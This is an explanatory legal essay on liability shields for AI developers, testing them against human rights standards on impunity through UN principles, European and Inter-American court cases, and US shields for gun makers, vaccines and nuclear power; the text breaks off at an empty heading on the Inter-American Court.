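# Liability shields for AI developers and the human rights test for impunity

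## What impunity means in human rights law, and what a liability shield is

A liability shield is a rule that reduces or removes someone's legal responsibility for harm. Legislatures have granted shields to particular industries for decades, and some have now passed or debated them for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In human rights law, impunity means that nobody can bring those responsible for violations to account. Some shields create impunity, but others have milder effects, such as limiting what a victim can collect or moving her claim from a court to a fund, and should not be called impunity.

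In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to sort incoming patients by urgency, and the system sends home a woman who is having a stroke. She survives, badly disabled, and sues the company that built it. Her country has a statute that exempts such companies from lawsuits, so the judge dismisses the claim. Nobody asks how the company tested the system, or whether its engineers knew that it missed strokes in younger patients. In a neighboring country with no such statute, another woman suffers the same injury and sues. Her lawyers get the test records, the engineers give evidence, and she loses because the court finds that the company took reasonable care. Neither woman receives compensation, but the second got an inquiry into what happened and who was to blame, and the definition of impunity depends on whether such an inquiry is possible.

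Real lawsuits are less clear-cut than the invented case. In July 2026, a US judge dismissed a suit over child sexual abuse material on Apple's iCloud storage service, citing Section 230, a federal statute that protects online platforms, according to The American Bazaar's *Court dismisses lawsuit against Apple* (2026). That suit did not involve AI. The same month, Google was ordered to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says its AI defamed him with false statements, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The ruling only allowed his suit to continue. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the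 company argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to alert anyone. Any defendant can make that argument, and if it succeeds, the claimant will lose under the same general law that covers a car maker or a landlord. She may also lose before anyone has examined much evidence, so people who sue and lose do not always get the full inquiry described in the invented case.

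### The UN definition

Diane Orentlicher (2005), in *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights*, defined impunity as the "impossibility, de jure or de facto, of bringing the perpetrators of ...", whether in criminal, civil, administrative or disciplinary proceedings. Under this definition, they cannot be held to account because they face no inquiry that could lead to their being accused, arrested, tried and, if found guilty, given a fitting penalty and required to make reparations to their victims. Orentlicher was the independent expert the United Nations had appointed to update an older text.

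Accountability is impossible de jure, or in law, when a statute bars the claim or no criminal offence covers the conduct. This is easier to spot than impossibility de facto, or in fact, where the claim exists on paper but nobody in the victim's position could realistically bring it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 24* (2017) lists the usual causes when the defendant is a company: much of the evidence is in the company's own files, legal aid is missing, the law gives large numbers of victims no way to sue together, and a parent company can avoid liability for what its subsidiary did. The evidence problem is serious with AI, since the developer normally holds the training records and test results that would explain a failure. The committee accepts that courts may have good reason to shift the burden of proof to a company when it alone knows the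 relevant facts.

A shield can block one of the four kinds of proceedings and leave the others open. In the hospital case, criminal proceedings would mean a prosecutor charging the company or one of its managers. Civil proceedings would be the patient's own claim for money. In administrative proceedings, a medical regulator might fine the company or take the product off the market. In disciplinary proceedings, a professional body can strike off a doctor, but most software developers belong to no body with that power, so these proceedings are usually unavailable against them even without a shield. Read strictly, the definition covers only cases where none of the four kinds is possible. A law that stops patients from suing but leaves the regulator and the prosecutor their powers falls outside it, unless those officials never act, which would make accountability impossible in practice even though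 the law allows it.

The definition requires an inquiry that could lead to a conviction or an award, but it guarantees neither, so a company that wins after a fair trial has not enjoyed impunity. Penalties and reparation are separate items in Orentlicher's list, and one cannot replace the other. A fine paid to the treasury, for example, does nothing for a disabled patient. Under the same principles, reparation must cover all the injuries the victim suffered. It includes restitution (returning her, as far as possible, to the position she was in before), compensation, rehabilitation such as medical care, and what lawyers call satisfaction, which includes a public acknowledgement of responsibility.

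The wording comes from *Question of the impunity of perpetrators of human rights violations* (1997), which the French jurist Louis Joinet wrote for a UN sub-commission. Orentlicher kept it almost unchanged in 2005. Joinet had dictatorships in mind. In the 1970s, he recounts, campaigners in Latin America demanded amnesty for political prisoners, and amnesty stood for freedom. In the 1980s, declining military regimes began to pass amnesties for themselves, and amnesty came to look like "insurance on impunity". Human rights bodies later set limits on such laws. Joinet based his response on three rights of victims: to know what happened, to obtain justice and to receive reparation. He added measures to prevent the violations from happening again.

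Companies barely appear in this scheme. Joinet wanted commissions of inquiry to identify any "private entities implicated" in a system of state violations, and Orentlicher's version lets them look at how other actors facilitated violations. Neither text is legally binding. Joinet described his principles as guidance rather than legal standards in the strict sense. In *Impunity*, the commentary that accompanied the update, Orentlicher (2005) repeated this point and added that such guidance should still agree with the law that does bind states.

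### The wider Principle 1

Orentlicher put a second, broader statement at the front of the updated text. Under Principle 1, impunity arises when states fail in their duties to investigate violations, take measures against the perpetrators, give victims effective remedies and ensure they receive reparation, secure the right to know the truth, and take other steps to prevent a recurrence. For suspected crimes, the measures against perpetrators are prosecution, trial and punishment. Most of this was in Joinet's eighteenth principle, and Orentlicher explains that she moved it forward to stress the need for a comprehensive approach.

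The commentary also largely settles how the two statements fit together. Orentlicher kept the narrow definition and asked readers to read it in light of Principle 1. A state that fulfills one duty, for instance by prosecuting, is still bound by the others, including those on reparation and the right to know.

The difference matters for any law that bars private lawsuits but leaves public enforcement intact. Under the narrow definition there is no impunity, because a regulator or prosecutor could still open an inquiry. Under Principle 1 the state may still have failed, since the patient has no remedy and a regulator's fine will not pay for her care. It seems better to reserve the word "impunity" for cases in which no channel works, in law or in fact, and to call this case a denial of remedy. A denial of remedy is still a serious charge against a state, so pointing out that prosecutors have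 kept their powers does little to defend the law.

Under the narrow reading, a government could leave one obscure offence on the books and claim that accountability survives. The words "de facto" address this risk, because an offence that no prosecutor could prove against an AI developer, or that no prosecutor ever tries to prove, is weak evidence of accountability.

### Companies, abuses and the duty of the state

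All of this assumes a perpetrator of violations, and strictly speaking, a private company does not commit human rights violations. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them and generally put no direct obligations on companies. The law of armed conflict is an exception. From 2005, John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, led the UN's work on what responsibilities this leaves for companies. That work resulted in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles for states and businesses.

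States and businesses have different obligations, so the terms for the harm they cause also differ. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), "violation" normally refers to harm by a state in breach of its obligations, and "abuse" to harm by anyone else, here a business. The harm must take away or reduce someone's ability to enjoy a human right. A missed stroke clearly qualifies, since it affects the rights to life and health, but a bug that costs a retailer a day's sales usually would not.

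The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights names three situations in which a company's act counts as the state's own: the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control, the law gives it governmental powers, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A developer running a system for a ministry under a public contract might fall under the first, but one selling to private hospitals would not.

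When an ordinary private developer commits an abuse, the state's responsibility arises from its duty to protect. A state has to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by private parties. Ruggie's text treats this as a standard of conduct, so the state is responsible for its own failure to take those steps, not for every wrong that a company commits. The four steps overlap heavily with the list in Principle 1, which is why it makes sense to speak of impunity for a company at all. A state that leaves a developer's abuse without investigation, punishment or redress commits a violation of its own.

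A liability shield fits this structure well because it is an act of the state. It is enough to ask what parliament did to the patient's means of redress, whether or not it had any part in the software that sent her home. In a close example, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that a state would breach its duty to protect by exempting certain projects or areas from laws that protect the rights in the treaty. The committee also holds that victims should be able to sue a company directly responsible for the harm, and that they should have access to reparation whether or not anyone is criminally liable. But it leaves some room for justification. A state fails in its separate duty to respect rights when it puts business interests ahead of them "without adequate justification", and governments that defend a shield will argue that it is justified.

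The committee's interpretation has a practical limit because many of the leading AI developers are American, and the United States has signed but never ratified the treaty the committee interprets. The companion treaty on civil and political rights does bind the United States, and it can also require a state to protect people from harm by private parties, to the extent that the right in question can apply between private persons.

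### The three pillars of the Guiding Principles

Ruggie's framework has three pillars. States have a duty to protect human rights. Companies have a responsibility to respect those rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and deal with any harm they are involved in. Victims must have access to an effective remedy, through courts or other means. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body on human rights, endorsed the text on 16 June 2011.

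The Guiding Principles remain soft law, meaning that they carry authority but are not legally binding. States cannot ratify them, and they are not intended to create new obligations. The United Nations nonetheless rejects the label "voluntary", because the state duty in the first pillar comes from binding treaties. By 2014, all states had ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and 80 per cent had ratified four or more. An injured patient could not win a case by citing the Guiding Principles alone, but she could use them to argue about what an existing treaty requires.

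The United Nations commentary on the second pillar separates a company's responsibility to respect rights from its legal liability, which national law largely defines. A legislature can therefore shield a developer from lawsuits without removing that responsibility. A developer with full immunity should still help repair harm it caused, but if it refuses, pressure to do so can come only from contracts, investors and public opinion.

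Companies are also supposed to carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually identifying what harm they may do, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them. The commentary warns companies that this work will not by itself "automatically and fully absolve them from liability". That warning is relevant to any law that would protect developers from suit because they had completed the required paperwork. It is addressed to businesses and does not forbid legislatures to grant a defence, but a law that lets a completed checklist defeat every claim gives due diligence more weight than Ruggie did.

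Under the third pillar, states should not erect barriers that keep legitimate cases out of court where a court is an essential part of the remedy or where no effective alternative exists. A barrier might therefore be acceptable where a good alternative exists. According to the commentary, the cost of suing can be an appropriate deterrent to cases without merit, but becomes a problem when it goes beyond that. Other UN bodies put more weight on courts. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, considers that access to every kind of remedy ultimately depends on effective courts. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights regards other mechanisms as useful additions that should not generally replace courts.

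### Fault, and the people who might answer for it

National law decides what an injured person can claim, and much of it classifies claims by fault. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. The claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. OpenAI's argument in the Florida case is about duty. If any careful firm would have tested a triage system on younger patients, a developer that released its system without doing so was negligent. Human rights due diligence is a similar standard, which the United Nations describes as what a "reasonable and prudent enterprise" needs to do in its circumstances.

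Recklessness, which is worse, means knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk, as when the managers knew from the tests that the system missed strokes and shipped it anyway. Strict liability is responsibility without proof of fault. When it applies to defective products, the patient has to prove that the system was defective and that the defect injured her, and the developer cannot defend itself by showing that it took care.

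These distinctions determine how much a shield takes away. A lawmaker might protect developers from negligence claims but still allow claims for recklessness. To prove recklessness, a claimant must show what the company knew, and the evidence is in its internal messages and test reports. If she must plead that knowledge in detail before a court will order the company to disclose them, the surviving claim may be of little use to her.

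The effect of a shield also depends on whom it covers. The developer builds or trains an AI system, and the deployer, here the hospital, uses it. A firm that runs its own model is both. When a shield covers only the developer, the patient can often still sue the hospital, as the shield's defenders can point out. That helps her less when the hospital could not inspect the model and used it as instructed. If the hospital took reasonable care, her claim against it will fail, and the shield prevents her from recovering from the developer.

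Systems that act on their own make it even harder to find the responsible person. In *Ninth Circuit*, Mike Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, discusses an August 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western United States. The court held that under the federal hacking law, a person, not an AI agent, is the one "accessing" a computer. Masnick thinks the hard part is working out which person.

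### Kinds of liability shield

The main types of shield are easiest to compare when applied to the same injury. In each line below, the patient who was sent home with a stroke is trying to recover damages from the developer.

- Full immunity: a statute bars claims against the developer even if it was at fault, and her case ends there.
- Safe harbour: an immunity or defence applies only if the developer has met stated conditions, so she cannot recover if it published a safety plan before release.
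- Defence for compliance: she can bring her case, but the developer defeats it by proving that the system met the official accuracy standard.
- Cap on damages: she wins, her care will cost $3 million, and the law lets her collect $500,000.
- Replacement scheme: the law restricts lawsuits and pays victims from a fund or compulsory insurance, so she files a claim with the fund.
- Preemption: her state allows the lawsuit, and a federal law displaces the state's rule. A savings clause, if Congress includes one, keeps named claims such as ordinary injury suits alive.
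- Absence of any right to sue: no statute exempts the developer, because no law ever gave her a claim. A regulator can fine the company for breaking the safety rules, and she cannot rely on those rules in court.

Real laws mix these types. A safe harbour may protect only against negligence claims, and a replacement scheme may come with a cap. The label alone is also a poor guide to a shield's severity, because a safe harbour with demanding conditions could leave a victim better off than a cap set at a trivial sum.

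Human rights law does not rule out every item on the list. Orentlicher allows for reparation through publicly funded programmes set up by legislation, so a compensation fund can fit within human rights law. Under her principles, victims should also have a say in designing such programmes and be able to seek redress from the perpetrator. A fund that pays promptly without determining fault may serve the patient's immediate needs better than five years in court. But unless some other body has the power to investigate, no one may learn why the system missed her stroke. A cap allows that inquiry but cuts the reparation, which is supposed to cover all of her injuries.

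When a shield takes effect can matter as much as its type. It may block a lawsuit at the start, or it may protect the defendant from liability once the case is under way. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, attacks another August 2026 decision of the same appeals court, which held that Section 230 is only a defence against liability and gives no immunity from the lawsuit itself. Masnick argues that the statute's whole value lay in letting courts dismiss bogus cases at the earliest moment. This is a serious argument, since a company can win every case and still pay heavily for lawyers. But early dismissal also ends well-founded cases that the statute covers, before the developer has had to produce any test records.

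## How human rights bodies judge a legal exemption

Much of the case law on liability shields comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States is not one of them. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing when a person's civil rights are in dispute, and the court reads it as also giving people a right to bring the dispute before a judge. The leading cases involve company inspectors, police, social workers and a space agency. In each case, national law stopped someone from suing a protected defendant, as a shield would stop the stroke patient from suing the developer.

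### Immunity for broad categories of people

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Fayed v. the United Kingdom* (1994) arose from three brothers' purchase of Harrods' parent company in 1985. A rival company accused them of lying about where the money came from. The government appointed inspectors, who concluded that the brothers had dishonestly misrepresented their origins and wealth, and the government published their report. English law gave the inspectors a defence of privilege against any defamation suit, so the brothers complained to the European Court that they had no way to challenge the findings in court.

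The judges accepted that a state may limit access to its courts if the limit leaves the essence of the right intact, pursues a legitimate aim, and uses means reasonably proportionate to that aim. They added that a state could not, free of Strasbourg's control, remove a whole range of civil claims from the courts or "confer immunities from civil liability on large groups or categories of persons". Critics of a liability shield will want to quote this passage, which makes such immunities subject to review but does not forbid them.

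The brothers lost because the inspectors needed to be able to write frankly and had worked under safeguards. The inspectors had to act fairly, they showed the brothers their provisional conclusions, and an English court could have reviewed the report for unfairness or for findings without evidence. The government had also promised to delay publication if the brothers went to court, which they never did. The judges accepted that some damage to reputation would go uncompensated so that investigations could be independent. A defender of AI shields can cite that result, but a developer's immunity would often prevent an inquiry, which is what the inspectors' immunity protected.

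### A bar on suing, or no right to sue

*Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a London teacher who had formed a disturbing attachment to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In March 1988 the teacher shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded the boy. The family sued the police for negligence, saying officers had known about the teacher's behaviour for months. English judges dismissed the claim before trial because an earlier ruling protected the police from negligence suits over how they investigate and suppress crime.

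The Strasbourg judges agreed that the rule had a legitimate aim, which was to keep fear of lawsuits from making the police less effective. But they objected to treating it as a complete defence regardless of the degree of negligence or the severity of the harm. The government pointed out that the family could have sued the killer or a psychiatrist. The judges replied that the family would not have learned from either suit why the police had not acted sooner, and that they were entitled to have the police account for themselves in court. The judges did not find that the police had been negligent, and by seventeen votes to three they found no breach of the right to life.

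Three years later the court retreated from *Osman*. According to the Council of Europe's *Z. and others v. the United Kingdom*, social services monitored a family for four and a half years while four children went through experiences that a child psychiatrist called "horrific". The children sued the local authority, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the authority owed them no duty of care. The children then took their case to Strasbourg, relying on *Osman*.

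This time the European Court of Human Rights said it had to review the understanding of English negligence law behind its reasoning in *Osman*. It now accepted that when English judges ask whether it is fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty of care, they are deciding whether a claim exists at all, not applying an immunity that blocks an existing claim. Article 6 protects access to court for the rights that national law recognizes, but does not determine what those rights are. The House of Lords had heard full legal argument and weighed the policy reasons on both sides, so the court found no breach of Article 6.

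The children still had no remedy, and the court found that this gap breached Article 13, which requires an effective national remedy for violations of the Convention. Britain conceded that the other routes to redress were inadequate. The criminal injuries board could not pay for the consequences of neglect, and nobody could enforce an ombudsman's recommendation. The court held that victims need some mechanism for establishing whether officials or public bodies are liable, and that compensation for non-financial harm should in principle also be available when the breach concerns the right to life or the ban on inhuman treatment. It declined to decide whether only a court could provide both.

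*Z* lets a legislature avoid Article 6 through careful drafting. A statute providing that "no one may sue a developer" looks like an immunity, while one providing that "a developer owes no duty of care to the people affected by its system" looks like a definition of the right. The stroke patient loses under either. The court had admitted in *Fayed* that the difference may be "no more than a question of legislative technique", and one of its judges, Sieb Martens, thought it immaterial and would have gone straight to whether the limit was justified. Martens's approach is better for judging AI laws because it depends on what the law does to the victim, but *Z* is the safer guide to how the Strasbourg court would rule.

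### Another route to redress

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British systems programmers, worked from 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, always on contracts with outside firms. When the work ended in 1990, they asked the German labour courts to recognize them as employees of the agency. The agency invoked the immunity its member states had given it, and the men lost in three levels of court without a hearing on the merits.

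In *Case of Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that protecting international organisations from interference by individual governments was a legitimate aim. In assessing proportionality, the court considered as a material factor whether Waite and Kennedy had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights". It noted that the European Space Agency had an independent appeals board and that the men could claim damages from the firms that had hired them out, and it found no breach.

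This was generous to Germany, because nobody knew whether the appeals board would have accepted the two men as staff, which was the point in dispute. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened cases at the time, had split seventeen to fifteen. The court also doesn't always require an alternative. In 2013 it upheld the United Nations' immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, although they could not sue the organisation anywhere else.

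The European Court of Human Rights is also lenient towards old constitutional immunities. In *Green v. the United Kingdom* (2025), a member of Parliament had used parliamentary privilege to name a man whose identity an injunction was protecting until trial. The court found no violation. It left the decision about how far to restrain members mainly to parliaments, and noted that most European states give such speech absolute protection. It also observed that the British rule had some controls.

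An AI company would have trouble using these arguments, because it is not a parliament or an organisation that states set up by treaty, and no long-standing practice exempts software makers from being sued. A government defending a shield would probably have to argue that it promotes investment and innovation. A court could accept those aims as legitimate and still ask why they require leaving a disabled patient without any remedy.

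### Deaths from dangerous activities

On 28 April 1993, methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the refuse buried several houses in the slum beside it. Maşallah Öneryıldız lost nine members of his family. Experts had reported two years earlier that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council opposed a district mayor's attempt to have the site closed and did not install gas extraction, which the European Court of Human Rights later thought would not have been an excessive burden. Two mayors were convicted only of neglecting their duties and received suspended fines worth less than ten euros.

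In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights restated its ordinary rule that the state need not always prosecute when a death is unintentional, since civil, administrative or even disciplinary remedies may be enough. It made an exception for dangerous activities for which public authorities are responsible. If officials fully realised the likely consequences and still failed to take the necessary measures, a failure to prosecute them may violate the right to life, whatever other remedies the victims have. The state must also open an investigation itself, without waiting for the families to act, partly because the authorities are often the only ones who know enough to work out what went wrong. Victims do not, however, have a right to a conviction.

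Dissenting judges of the European Court of Human Rights thought the majority had acted like another court of appeal by faulting Turkey because its courts had not applied a particular article of its criminal code. The court ordinarily accepts civil remedies alone for unintentional deaths. It confirmed that rule in *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), again with exceptions, including one for cases where a private person is accused of voluntarily and recklessly disregarding legal duties. A separate opinion in a later case about a grenade disagreed with the rule, calling it "problematic" to accept only civil remedies for such deaths.

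That exception fits an AI company better than the rubbish tip case does, because the tip was public. Suppose a developer broke a safety law by shipping the triage system after its own tests showed that it missed strokes, and a patient died. A European state that had made prosecution impossible would struggle to defend the exemption before the court, even if the family could still sue for compensation. If the developer had merely been careless, the right to sue would probably satisfy the court.

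### Amnesties, and the limits on clemency

The strictest rulings come from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In 1991, members of a Peruvian army death squad killed fifteen people at a party in Barrios Altos, a district of Lima. When a judge began to investigate in 1995, Congress passed an amnesty law. The judge refused to apply it, and Congress passed a second law that barred the courts from reviewing the first. In *Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001), the Court held that both laws lacked legal effect.

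*Report of the independent expert to update the Set of Principles* (Orentlicher, 2005) quotes a formula that the court has since repeated. The formula declares inadmissible all amnesties, time limits and "measures designed to eliminate responsibility" that are intended to prevent the investigation and punishment of serious violations, such as torture, extrajudicial execution and forced disappearance. Without the condition about intent and serious violations, the quoted words would cover every liability shield.

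*Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011) concerned an exemption that voters had upheld. In 1976, security forces took a pregnant Argentine woman to Uruguay, where she gave birth and then disappeared. A 1986 law blocked prosecutions for crimes of that period, and Uruguayans declined to overturn it in two popular votes. The court held that democratic approval could not make the law valid under international law.

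The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, to which the United States is a party. In General Comment No. 31 (2004), parts of which Orentlicher quotes, the committee says that failing to bring perpetrators to justice can be a separate breach of the treaty, notably for torture, arbitrary killing and enforced disappearance. It also says that states may not relieve public officials or state agents of personal responsibility for such violations through amnesties or prior legal immunities and indemnities. Prior immunities are granted before the harm occurs, as AI shields are. But the committee was writing about people who act for the state, so the passage would apply directly only in unusual cases, such as a contractor's staff running an interrogation on a ministry's behalf.

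Four of the UN principles against impunity provide more detail. Under Principle 22, states should guard against the abuse of rules such as amnesties, time limits and official immunities. Orentlicher objects there to abuse that fosters impunity, not to the rules themselves.

Principle 24 limits clemency, even when it is meant to promote peace. People responsible for serious crimes under international law cannot benefit from it until the state has met its duties to investigate and prosecute, or another court with jurisdiction has tried them. Clemency also does not affect victims' right to reparation and must not prejudice their right to know.

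Under Principle 28, offenders who disclose their violations may receive a lighter sentence, but disclosure "cannot exempt" them from criminal or other responsibility. The principle is a poor fit for safe harbours that reward developers for publishing safety plans, because such plans are published before any harm occurs. It would apply more closely to a law that cancelled a developer's liability for an accident because the company had reported it.

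Principle 32 gives all victims access to a "readily available, prompt and effective remedy" in any of the four kinds of proceedings. In the commentary, Orentlicher adds that particularly serious violations require a remedy before a judge. She also warns that victims may see compensation as an attempt to buy their silence if the state takes no other steps towards justice.

These rules were written for grave crimes, mostly committed by states, and they apply to companies only by analogy. *Barrios Altos* concerned a massacre, which is far graver than a careless software release, so it would be silly to cite it against an ordinary product liability reform. The part that applies best to companies is Principle 24's distinction between what a state may forgive and what it still owes the victim.

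### Texts on business and on AI

The texts that do address companies are weaker. Under Principle 26 of the UN's Guiding Principles, states should make their courts effective in cases of business-related abuse, including by considering ways to reduce legal and practical barriers. The word "considering" commits a government to very little. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights asks for more in General Comment No. 24. It says victims should have prompt access to an independent public authority that can decide whether a violation took place, order it to stop and order reparation.

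One treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, deals specifically with AI. Its Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, but only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require remedies, and consistent with the state's own legal system. The article therefore creates hardly any new right to compensation.

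It is more useful on evidence, because it requires states to ensure that information about systems with a significant potential effect on human rights is documented and given to the bodies authorised to see it. Where appropriate, the people affected must also get this information, in enough detail to contest a decision. Affected people must also have an effective way to complain to the authorities. If the hospital's triage system fell under these rules, the patient would have a better chance of learning how it had ranked her.

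The treaty lets each state choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or to deal with those companies through other appropriate measures. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day. Signing does not bind a state to Article 14. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that have ratified.

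### Is there a right to sue, and is punishment the point?

Defenders of shields can fairly say that there is no general human right to sue a private company for damages. *Z* supports this, as does Principle 32, which does not require a remedy to be a civil suit. It would be odd to accuse New Zealand of impunity for barring most personal injury suits since the 1970s, because it compensates injured people through a public scheme.

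Human rights law requires a remedy even where it does not require a lawsuit. In *Z* the court found that the missing claim did not violate one article, but that the lack of any adequate substitute violated another. New Zealand provided a substitute for the lawsuits it abolished, so a legislature that abolishes them without one cannot rely on its example. Exempting a single industry from a general negligence law that already covers it also looks much more like the immunity described in *Fayed* than like a choice about what rights people should have.

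Karen Engle, a law professor at the University of Texas, objects to the anti-impunity movement as a whole. In *Anti-Impunity and the Turn to Criminal Law in Human Rights* (2015), she argues that human rights advocates, who once defended people against the penal power of the state, now treat prosecution as the main answer to abuse. In her view, searching for individual culprits distracts from the economic and political conditions behind the harm and makes the movement depend on police and prisons that it used to distrust. The historian Samuel Moyn has made related criticisms. For AI, the worry would be that a campaign ends with one engineer convicted while hospitals keep buying untested systems because they are cheap.

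Engle is right about much of this, and *Barrios Altos* and *Gelman* are examples of the trend. The criticism has less force against people who oppose AI shields, because they mostly want to preserve civil liability. The stroke patient wants an explanation and payment for her care. Still, the criticism is a reason not to fail a law under the test merely because nobody goes to prison. The test should require criminal proceedings only for the kind of conduct described in *Öneryıldız* and the exceptions in *Tănase*.

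### Six questions

No court or treaty sets out a single test for AI liability shields. The following questions are a synthesis of the authorities above.

1. **Does the exemption cover harm to life, body, liberty or equality?** A wrongful arrest after a false face match counts, and so does a hiring system that rejects women. A law that touches only commercial losses can stop here.
2. **Which criminal, civil, administrative or disciplinary channels remain, and against whom?** *Waite and Kennedy* makes alternatives relevant. *Osman*, whose reasoning on this point is still persuasive although *Z* undercut its legal basis, explains why a claim against someone else may be a poor substitute.
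3. **Can the facts still be established and known to victims?** Some body must be able to demand the test records, and a confidential settlement or a sealed file may leave the victim knowing nothing.
4. **Does someone still owe and pay reparation?** The payer may be the developer, an insurer or a public fund. It must have the money, and the sum must bear some relation to the injury.
5. **Is the exemption limited, aimed at a legitimate end and proportionate, and what level of fault does it excuse?** A shield against negligence claims that expires after three years is easier to justify than a permanent one that also covers recklessness.
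6. **Do the remaining channels work in practice?** The evidence here is budgets, legal costs, past investigations and actual payments.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. The verdict is **impunity** if the exemption covers serious harm of the kind in the first question and no remaining channel could, in law or in fact, bring the developer to account. Compensation alone does not avoid this verdict, because a fund may pay every victim while nobody can investigate the company. The verdict is **restricted remedy** if at least one channel works but the victim loses an inquiry, reparation or a claim without a sufficient justification or substitute. The worst form of this is the denial of remedy discussed earlier, in which a regulator can act but the victim gets nothing. The verdict is **compatible** if the facts can be established, someone pays the victim, a working channel can still bring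 the developer to account and the limits on the victim's claim are proportionate. An exemption that does not cover human rights harms is also compatible.

Suppose police in an invented country arrest a man because a private company's face recognition system matched him to a robber. He spends nine days in jail before they find the mistake. A statute there bars every civil claim against developers that publish their accuracy figures.

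The harm is to his liberty, and also to equality if the system makes more errors with faces like his. He can sue the police, who pay him for the nine days. The data protection regulator can inspect the company's records and fine it, and has done so in a dozen cases, but the law keeps its findings secret from victims. Encouraging companies to publish accuracy figures is a legitimate aim, but it does not explain why the statute also protects a developer that knew its figures were false. This counts as a restricted remedy because the regulator can still hold the company to account, but the man cannot find out what the company did.

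Even though the police had compensated the victims, a human rights body would find that the developer had impunity if the regulator had no staff and had never opened a case, and no criminal offence covered the developer's conduct. Parliament could make the original statute compatible with human rights law by limiting the exemption to negligence and requiring the regulator to give victims its findings, provided the police still paid full compensation.

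## Earlier industry shields: guns, vaccines and nuclear power

The United States has long shielded gun makers, vaccine makers and nuclear power companies from some or all of the lawsuits they would otherwise face. The gun makers' statute bars claims without providing an alternative. People injured by vaccines must first seek compensation from a public fund. People hurt in a nuclear accident can still sue, but Congress has capped what the industry can owe and required it to have that money available. These schemes are old enough that there is a record of what victims received.

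### The gun makers' statute

In the late 1990s, Chicago, New Orleans and other cities sued gun makers over what shootings were costing them. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars civil suits and administrative proceedings against gun manufacturers, dealers and their trade associations when the harm results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. Neither governments nor private claimants can seek damages, injunctions or fines in such cases. The act also required courts to dismiss pending suits.

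The Act has six exceptions, most of them narrow:

- A victim can sue someone convicted of transferring a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug trafficking crime.
- She can sue a seller who handed a gun to a person he should have known was dangerous, or whose breach of a safety statute counts as negligence.
- She can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns, if the breach was a proximate cause of her injury (close enough to it for the law to assign responsibility).
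- A buyer can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
- Anyone injured by a defective gun can sue over the defect, but not if the shot was a deliberate criminal act.
- The US Attorney General can enforce the federal gun laws.

Most of the important litigation concerns the exception for knowing breaches of a statute. After a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, families sued Remington, which made the rifle, under Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. They argued that the company's advertising had promoted the weapon for offensive, military-style use. Connecticut's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

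Mexico tried to use the same exception. In 2021 it sued seven manufacturers in a US court, accusing them of negligent practices that armed the drug cartels (ICIJ, *Human rights court calls on governments to crack down on weapons trafficking*, 2026). It alleged that they supplied dealers they knew were breaking the law, failed to police those dealers, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels.

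In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the statute barred the suit. To use the exception, Mexico had to show that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a person aids and abets a crime by joining in it and wanting it to succeed, not just by knowing about it and failing to stop it. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers had aided. Just Security's *Firearms Trafficking Comes to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* quotes the justices as nonetheless having "little doubt" that some illegal sales occur and that the manufacturers know it.

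The case ended on the complaint alone, so no court examined the manufacturers' internal records. Mexico needed evidence of the companies' intent, and most of it would be in those records. In Mexico's separate suit against five Arizona gun stores, the two sides are exchanging evidence. That evidence may show how the stores sold their guns, but it is less likely to show why manufacturers kept supplying particular dealers.

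The two sides also dispute how many of the cartels' guns are American. According to Just Security, US officials traced 18,249 of 25,884 guns seized in Mexico in 2024, about 70 per cent, to the United States. Larry Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the American gun industry's trade association, objects that tracing figures cover only the guns Mexico chooses to submit. Keane (2026) points out in *Mexico's Attempt to Co-Opt International Courts for Gun Control Falls Flat* that Mexico submitted only about a quarter of the guns it seized in 2008. This weakens any estimate of the American share, but the traced guns alone number in the thousands each year.

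### What the Inter-American Court left open

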